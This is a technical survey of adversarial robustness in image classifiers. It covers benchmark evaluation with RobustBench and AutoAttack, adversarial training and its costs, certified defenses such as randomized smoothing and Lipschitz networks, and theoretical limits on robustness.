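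The larger counts of broken defenses are mostly not the result of attackers picking easy targets. The ICLR 2018 study covered every accepted paper that met its criteria, and the detection study took the first seven papers on the subject. Tramèr and colleagues chose peer-reviewed defenses that illustrated different ideas, and they published the results for every one they initially selected. Croce and Hein left out some defenses because their authors did not reply or could not supply a model, which may have favored better-documented work. The later attacks on AI-Guardian and SABRE were published after each defense's evaluation showed clear signs of trouble. Because these two defenses were chosen individually, we cannot use them to estimate what share of recent defenses would fail.

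### What standard tests have improved

The field now has a common test, RobustBench, and claims that pass it are more reliable than older ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. RobustBench accepts only classifiers that standard attacks can test properly, and Croce and colleagues set three conditions for this. The classifier must generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and not run an optimization loop while classifying. They argue that defenses that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often only make gradient attacks harder.

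The figures for the admissible networks look stable. For the three leading entries in the 2021 version of their paper, all adversarially trained, the lowest accuracy under any known attack was within 0.06 points of the accuracy under AutoAttack. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines on adaptive attacks with greatly reducing the number of poor defenses that attract attention. However, AI-Guardian and SABRE both passed peer review years after those guidelines appeared.

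AutoAttack, the common test, can still overstate robustness. k-WTA's designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for one of their networks, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reran the Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if the Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a query attack should find little that they missed. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking even in networks that are differentiable throughout.

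The admission rules also exclude many of the defenses that most need testing, including diffusion purifiers and other randomized defenses. Each of these needs its own adaptive attack, which takes work and leaves room for error. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the ranking and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear. They also worry that designers will tune new defenses to AutoAttack, so they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. Even an accurate score applies only to the changes that the budget allows, and they note that these may not represent what an attacker would do to a system in use.

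## How much protection does adversarial training give?

Among the defenses that other researchers have attacked, plain adversarial training has kept most of its claimed robustness. The best networks trained this way classify about 75% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while an ordinary network gets none right. But they make more mistakes than ordinary networks on unaltered images, and they are much less robust to kinds of changes that were not used in training.

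### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted changes, for example every δ that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, and E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is training. If the inner maximum is close to zero for some image, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses. In practice, nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. PGD only approximates it, so training produces a network that resists PGD, without a proof that it resists every permitted change.

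In each training step on CIFAR-10, the training program first adds random changes, within the budget, to a batch of images. It then holds the weights fixed and runs seven steps of PGD, changing each pixel value by 2 brightness levels at a time and clipping the total change at 8. The altered images keep their correct labels. The program uses the gradient of the loss on these images to adjust the weights and lower the loss. The next time it trains on the same pictures, it makes new altered images by attacking the updated weights from a new random start.

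Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Ten attack steps are now common. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

The worst-case image changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this procedure lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, from optimization, shows that in the smooth case the gradient at the worst-case image gives a direction that lowers this loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

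### Why the attack has to run during training

It would take less computation to make adversarial examples once, using other networks, and add them to the training data. The network would learn to handle those examples, but an attacker with its weights could find others that fool it. Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD reliably fools networks hardened with examples transferred from similar networks.

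The attack used in training also has to be strong enough. A network trained with the single-step gradient sign method at large budgets overfitted to the narrow set of images that this method produces. It did poorly on normal images and had no robustness to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same images as PGD, so single-step training can work. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for N-FGSM, a later single-step method that adds random noise first. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, N-FGSM reached 22.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 23.8% for training with ten-step PGD. With a budget of 32/255 in both training and testing, N-FGSM scored zero and PGD training scored 4.1%.

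Network size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate two groups of points but still cut through the small boxes of permitted changes around them, so a robust boundary has to be more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task from normal images.

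Training for longer can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) plots a typical run in which robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate is first cut, at epoch 100, and then declines as training continues. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Remedies include keeping the best intermediate version of the network and training on many more images.

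### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The early entries in the table below come from the RobustBench ranking's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, as it stood in late 2020. All robust accuracies are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. WideResNet is a standard network design, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
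|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 with extra unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% |

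The last entry came from modifying the network after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operation before each activation function that compares every internal value with that channel's average over the training set and outputs the average if the two are close. Amini and colleagues argue that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but can be exploited by an attacker. They chose how close a value must be by trying several thresholds and keeping the one that gave the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

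The gradient through this operation is zero inside the band, which is why the operation was added only after training. It could also cause gradient masking. AutoAttack's query attack would probably expose severe masking, but milder masking could account for some of the gain, which is only 1.6 points.

Reaching this general level does not require the trick. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reached 74.97% without it, with higher clean accuracy, 95.76%. The model was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. *VanillaBench*, which counted RobustBench's entries in July 2026, still lists 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record and reports that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The record rose about 22 points in its first two years and has risen less than 10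 since.

On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255 is 62.12%, from a transformer that also uses MeanSparse and has a clean accuracy of 78.80%. The best figure without MeanSparse was 59.56%.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks normally report clean accuracy but rarely compare it with an undefended network's. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. It uses several baselines, including the best published accuracy on each dataset and the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design. It found published figures for the exact design of only 90 models. It used a related design for another 94 and found no match for the remaining two.

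| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy against same or related design | Exact matches only | Against the best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
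| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The last column overstates how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best undefended networks also have better designs and sometimes far more training data. The comparison by design is fairer, but it is weaker where the baseline has only a related design. For example, *VanillaBench* compares WideResNet-70-16 with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The most robust network on the ℓ2 list is even 0.17 points more accurate than its baseline, which probably reflects the baseline more than the defense. The most reliable estimate comes from ImageNet, where every match is exact and the average loss is about 8.5 points.

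More robust networks tend to lose less accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation size of 8/255 average 93.7% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best undefended network, while all the defended networks in that group average 12 points below it. On ImageNet, the ten most robust networks are still 13 points below the best undefended network.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. The record CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points less accurate than the best undefended one on normal images, but 75.3 points more accurate on attacked images, assuming the undefended network fails on all of them. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network breaks even when about 7% of inputs are attacks. For ImageNet, the break-even share is about 16%. If attacks are rarer, the defended network makes more errors overall, so an owner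 would want it only where an error caused by an attacker does much more damage than an ordinary one.

### What larger networks and more data add

Much of the rise in record robust accuracy came from larger networks and more training images. Several teams have used Adversarial Weight Perturbation, a 2020 training method, on different networks, which makes it useful for comparison. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists it at 50.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network. RobustBench lists it at 56.2% with a larger network and 60.0% with extra training images. On the small network, SOVR, a 2023 method, reached 49.4%, no better than the 2020 method.

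CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the extra images now come mostly from diffusion models. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on different mixtures of original and generated images and measured its accuracy under 40-step PGD. With original images alone, its accuracy was 56.9% under attack and 77.2% on clean images. When 90% of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Training on generated images alone worked almost as well as the best mixture.

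Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how far this could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the resulting losses. With training images of perfect quality, it reduces to

L(N, D) = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow, but E remains however much of either one adds. For generated images of lower quality, the floor is higher.

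The formula implied that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. A larger training run then set the record of 73.71%.

Robust accuracy is projected to level off near 90%. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors of 2024. The record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is only a rough guide, and this one assumes the same network design and training method. Still, it suggests that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem, even for 32-by-32-pixel images.

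Part of the shortfall comes from attacked images that people also misclassify. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong and asked three members of their team, and GPT-4, to label them. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because too few of the four labelers could recognize the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had in effect turned the image into one of a different animal or vehicle. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

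Three labelers from the research team are a small and not very independent sample. The images are also harder than average, because they include those that the network got wrong before any attack. Still, every labeler did at least 21 points worse on the altered images than on the originals, so the attacks confused people too. A budget of 8/255 was meant to leave a picture's content unchanged, but it does not always do so when the attack is aimed at a robust network. Even with a generous allowance for such changes, about 1,900 of the 10,000 test images fooled the network while remaining recognizable to people.

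How much data helps also depends on how a network uses it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, most of them without adversarial training. The attacks used no gradients and had no limit on how much they could change an image. They shifted colors, laid geometric patterns over the picture, pasted in objects, added blur and other corruptions, or used artistic versions of the object. The attack success rate was the share of correctly classified images that the model misclassified after the attack.

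Ten times more training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success rate, and ten times more parameters with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models are usually trained on more data, and once Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, data accounted for only 0.5 points and size for 12.5. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, far fewer than some of its rivals. These figures suggest that simply collecting more images does little for robustness. They do not contradict the gains from generated images on CIFAR-10, where the network was attacked on every image during training.

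### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to changes outside the set S. The simplest such change is a larger one of the same kind. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks remained robust at budgets up to the one used in training, but their digit classifier's accuracy dropped sharply slightly above its training budget of 0.3. Training for a larger budget helps only partly, because the task gets harder. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports results for small CIFAR-10 networks, each trained with ten-step PGD for the budget at which it was tested. Robust accuracy was 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255.

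An attacker can also change a small number of pixels completely. Training with an ℓ∞ budget never includes such images, because the budget forbids large changes to any pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied these sparse attacks on five ImageNet networks, four of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With at most 100 of about 50,000 pixels altered, its new attack lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than an established one. Accuracy figures for sparse attacks are therefore much less settled than AutoAttack scores, which have barely changed for the leading networks.

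*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) limited the total change to an image, then also capped the change to each number in it. The cap made little difference on undefended networks, because attacks that spread the change more widely succeeded almost as often. Its effect varied much more across adversarially trained networks, so a result for one way of distributing the change may not carry over to another.

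Training on one kind of image change can also protect against some related changes. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three copies of ResNet-50, a common network, with a geometric pattern laid over half of the images. The protection extended to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to colors absent from the training images. Six people shown the same kind of picture stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern. At that level, the best models failed on about 13% of the pictures that people recognized.

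### What 70% robust accuracy means to an attacker

A classifier with a robust accuracy of 70% misclassifies 30% of images under attack, but it would misclassify some of those even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 network with the record robust accuracy misclassifies 24.7% of all images under attack, including the 6.4% it gets wrong without one.

Many attackers need only one success. If each target falls with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success among n targets is

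1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3, the attacker's chance of succeeding on at least one target is 76% with four targets, as in Carlini's example, and 97% with ten. At the record robust accuracies, the chance with four targets is 68% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on ImageNet. To keep it to 5%, a network would need a robust accuracy of 98.7% for four targets and 99.95% for a hundred. Both figures are far above the 90% at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress to stop.

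The formula applies to separate targets whose outcomes are independent. It doesn't apply to four attempts on the same picture, because the 30% is the share of pictures that are vulnerable, and repeating an attack on a resistant picture achieves little. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on digits, one run of 100-step PGD left accuracy at 91.8%, and twenty runs per image left it at 89.3%. If the runs had been independent, accuracy after twenty would have been about 18%. Similar targets, such as neighboring frames of a video, also tend to have the same outcome. If their outcomes always match, attacking four of them gives the attacker no better chance than attacking one.

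Other departures from independence help the attacker. Someone with the weights can test the attack in private and submit only a picture that works, so the owner of the system never sees the failures. The 76% is then the chance that at least one of four pictures works. The attacker can also pick the pictures that look easiest to alter, or prepare forty instead of four. A picture that fools one copy of a network will also fool every identical copy.

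Adversarial training helps when the attacker must get one particular picture misclassified and stay within the perturbation budget. Such an attacker fails in 70% of cases, whereas an undefended network would almost always misclassify the picture. The defense also helps when the attacker can't keep retrying. An attacker who has neither the weights nor a good substitute must experiment on the live system, and if the owner closes the account after one failed attempt, the chance of success stays near 30%. Finally, the defense reduces harm that grows with the number of successful attacks. If a filter stops 70 of every 100 altered pictures that would otherwise have passed, it cuts the flow by 70%, at least until the sender can send about three times as many.

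## Can a defense be proved to work, or proved impossible?

Researchers have proved both, under different assumptions. For a given image, a proof can guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the classifier's answer. So far the guaranteed distances are small, and certified networks score well below the best adversarially trained ones. The impossibility theorems concern simplified data, and natural images differ from that data in ways that affect whether the theorems apply.

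### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used guarantee for large networks comes from replacing the classifier with one that is easier to analyze. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a new classifier, g, from any classifier f. To classify an image, g makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and returns the label that f gives most often.

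To certify an image, the procedure first runs 100 noisy copies through f and takes the most common label as its candidate. It then runs 100,000 new copies and counts the votes. If 90,300 of them get the candidate label, say "cat", a standard statistical bound gives 99.9% confidence that the true probability of "cat" is at least 0.90. Call that lower bound pA. All the other labels together have at most 0.10, so pB, the upper bound for the runner-up, is 0.10. If pA is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise the certified radius is

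R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 lie 1.28 above and below the middle, so they are 2.56 apart. With σ = 0.5, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64, in ℓ2 distance.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the votes. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ. All that Cohen and colleagues assume about f is that it labels at least 90% of the original cloud "cat". Among all classifiers with that property, the one that loses most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 1.28 standard deviations from the center of the cloud. After the shift, its share of "cat" votes is

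Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This stays above one half as long as the length of δ is less than 1.28 × 0.5, which is 0.64 again. The real network does at least this well. A classifier could have a flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote probabilities alone.

An ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers a change of 16 brightness levels to each of 100 input values, but a much smaller change per value if the attacker alters the whole picture. An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of input values. For 150,528 values, √d is 388, so the guarantee holds only up to 0.64/388, or about 0.42/255 per value. That is less than one brightness level, the smallest change an attacker could save to an image file, so the ℓ∞ guarantee has no practical effect on saved images. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need a radius of about 6.1. Even so, *Adversarial Detection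 for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites earlier work in which this conversion gave state-of-the-art ℓ∞ guarantees.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same votes, but it also makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, but only 12% at radius 3 with σ = 1, where accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. The number of noisy copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only 0.99993, which caps R at about 3.8σ.

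Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images, at 100,000 copies each, would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a label without certifying a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but with so few votes the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can raise that share by altering images so that the votes are nearly tied.

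### Bounding every layer

Verification works on the network itself. It tracks what a permitted change can do to every layer's outputs, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the simplest form, interval bound propagation. Each input value starts as a range of width 2ε around its true value. If a layer has weights W and constants b, the center μ and half-width r of the ranges become

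μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that only rises is applied to both ends of each range. If, at the last layer, the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer.

The ranges are safe but often far too wide, because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up with depth.

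A complete verifier eliminates the error in approximate bounds by splitting the problem into cases. The usual activation function sets negative values to zero, so each unit whose input could be negative or positive creates two cases. Fifty such units can create 2⁵⁰ combinations, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Melis and colleagues ran a leading verifier on the first ten images for each of their adversarially trained networks. It did not prove robustness for any image within 1,000 seconds, although one of the networks kept 42% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

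Networks therefore need training that keeps the ranges narrow. Melis and colleagues combined a loss computed from the interval bounds with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the resulting network had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack and the verifier proved 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. Its clean accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than the teacher's.

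Smoothing requires only querying the classifier, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to the smoothed classifier g instead of the original f. Layer bounds give a certain guarantee and work directly with the ℓ∞ distance, but they require the classifier's weights and must be adapted to each type of layer.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

A related approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the ℓ2 change in the input. If the correct label's score exceeds a rival's by m, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores, no input change with ℓ2 size below m/K can put the rival ahead. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that this certificate requires only one forward pass.

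Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid K for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that can each double a change give K = 1,024. Designers avoid this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length and so have a constant of exactly 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep the matrices orthogonal during training with little computation, and replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighboring pixels, with plain shifts of the image. Their networks had up to two billion weights, while earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million.

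### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no change to the image within the stated distance would alter the label. The smoothing figures below come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025).

| Method | Test set | Guaranteed distance | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
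| Layer bounds, Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| Layer bounds, Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet, a Lipschitz design | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
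| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | ℓ2 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | ℓ2 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |

The smoothing entry is an earlier method by Carlini and colleagues, which uses a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before classifying it. DiffPure does something similar, but here the vote and the radius formula prove the result, so it doesn't depend on how strong the attacks used to test it were. Sun and colleagues tried to improve on this method by choosing the amount of noise separately for each image. Their abstract reports gains of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet, but these are measured against another method that adapts the noise. In their table, the earlier method with the noise level σ fixed at 0.5 scored higher than the adaptive method at radii of 0.5, 1.0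 and 1.5. At radius 2, the adaptive method certified 17.0% of images and the fixed setting certified none.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 40.4%, while the best adversarially trained network keeps 75.3% accuracy under known attacks. Some of that gap may reflect attacks that nobody has found, but most of it is probably because the certified networks are much less accurate even on clean images.

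Smoothing has the best ImageNet results, but it takes a lot of computation. Using 10,000 copies of each image, Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with the standard method and 23 seconds with their own, on one high-end consumer graphics card. Hu and colleagues' networks need one forward pass per image, although training the largest took about 18 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors.

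In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) try to reduce computation by weakening the guarantee. Instead of training a new classifier, they add a quick test, calibrated on a sample of ordinary images, that decides whether to approve each prediction. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, the test needed one forward pass and approved 56% of images, while smoothing needed 1,950 passes and approved 70%. The test guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images will be approved after an attacker has changed their predicted label. An attacker who can choose which image to attack may be able to find one of these.

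### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, and the radii in the table are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each number in the image by less than one brightness level. A certificate also covers only one way of measuring change. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at that ℓ2 radius. Its accuracy was 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which permits changes up to twelve times as long. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly can change almost every pixel, so ordinary certificates are unlikely to cover that either.

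A certified answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be certified on every image. An attacker who changes a picture by more than its certified radius may reach a wrong label and get a certificate for the altered picture. If the attacker can change a picture only by a known amount, and the received picture's certified radius is larger than that amount, the original would have received the same label, but the owner of a deployed system usually can't verify that limit. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help an attacker by showing where not to search, and advise sharing certificates only with trusted users.

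The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved the robustness claims of a complete verifier because it had neglected rounding errors. Smoothing's guarantee requires that the attacker not know the noise in advance, so a program that reuses the same random numbers loses the guarantee. With a failure rate of 0.1% per image, up to 50 of 50,000 smoothing certificates could also be expected to be wrong.

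Mathematical approximations need the same care. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The ℓ1 radius limits the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. The method treats the network as linear around each image. This approximation yields a proof only if someone also bounds its error, so a gain this large needs an independent check.

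### Concentration of measure

Certified networks fall far short, and perhaps no classifier could do much better. One geometric argument for this is that in a space with many dimensions, a region that contains a small share of the data can be close to almost all of the data.

The clearest case is data from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of such data, the share that lies within ℓ2 distance r of an error is at least

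Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r )

With an error rate of 1%, at least half of all points are within 2.33 of an error, and 99% are within 4.65. These distances are very small in 150,528 dimensions, where a typical point is 388 from the center. Better accuracy hardly helps, because reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises the 2.33 to 4.75. The formula resembles the one for smoothing because the extreme example in both cases is a flat boundary.

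*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) made this argument for points on two spheres, one inside the other. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) extended it to data in the box of valid pixel values. All of these results assume that the classifier makes some errors, which is realistic, and that the data spread out in nearly every direction. The second assumption is much less realistic, because neighboring pixels in a photograph are usually similar and almost no random setting of the pixels looks like a photograph.

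Suppose that ImageNet pictures were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, roughly the spread in real pictures. A classifier that was wrong on a quarter of them would then have an error within distance 1 of more than 99.9% of them. The smoothed classifier in the table is wrong or abstains on 25.6% of real pictures, yet it has been proved to have no error within distance 1 of 52.4% of them. Natural images are therefore much less concentrated than the theorem requires for such a severe limit.

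Adding pixels doesn't by itself make a classifier harder to defend. Cohen and colleagues observed that a high-resolution picture stays recognizable under more noise than a small version of it, so smoothing can use a larger σ and certify a larger radius. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues estimated how concentrated standard image datasets are and found too little concentration to explain how vulnerable existing classifiers were. Concentration may still limit robustness, but nobody has shown that the limit is close to today's results.

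### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which a classifier must choose between robustness and accuracy. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each of thousands of weak features equals the class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

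Averaging d weak features cancels most of their noise. If η is 3/√d, the average points to the correct class 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η can make the weak features favor the wrong class on average, and the averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift that small cannot flip that feature.

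If the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data can't raise this limit, because it holds even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

The theorem depends on p being below 1. If some robust feature identified the class every time, a classifier could rely on it without losing accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between images with different labels in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, nearly seven times the budget of 8/255. So there is a function that labels all of those training images correctly and keeps each label fixed under any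 perturbation within the budget.

That result shows only that the images in the dataset don't conflict, not that a network can learn such a function or that the function would work on new images. Adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy in practice, but training on generated images has reduced the loss, so the bound can't be the whole explanation. The theorem gives a plausible reason for part of the loss, which is that ordinary networks gain accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse, but it doesn't show that the loss on natural images is unavoidable.

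### How much data and how large a network

Robustness might instead be possible but take a lot of data to learn. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes centered at +θ and −θ in d dimensions, with Gaussian noise around each center. Each coordinate of θ is typically about 1 in size, while the noise per coordinate is a small constant times d^(1/4), so the noise is much larger than the signal when d is large.

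A classifier can be accurate with one labeled example, which it uses as its list of weights. The errors in the individual weights are large, but they point in random directions and mostly cancel when the classifier adds up d terms. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by matching each change to the sign of its weight, errors included. The damage grows with the average size of the weights, and the learner can reduce it only by averaging over more examples. Robust accuracy requires on the order of ε²√d examples, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that, up to a logarithmic factor, no learning method can succeed with fewer.

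The gap depends on the type of data. In a second model, where inputs are +1 or −1 like black and white pixels, rounding each input to the nearer value removed the gap. Carmon and colleagues later showed that the additional examples in the Gaussian model don't need labels. Consistent with this, unlabeled and generated images both helped raise the CIFAR-10 record. The theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs would be enough, because photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds.

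Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a similar requirement for the size of the network. To fit n training examples with d input values each, a network with p weights must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√( nd / p )

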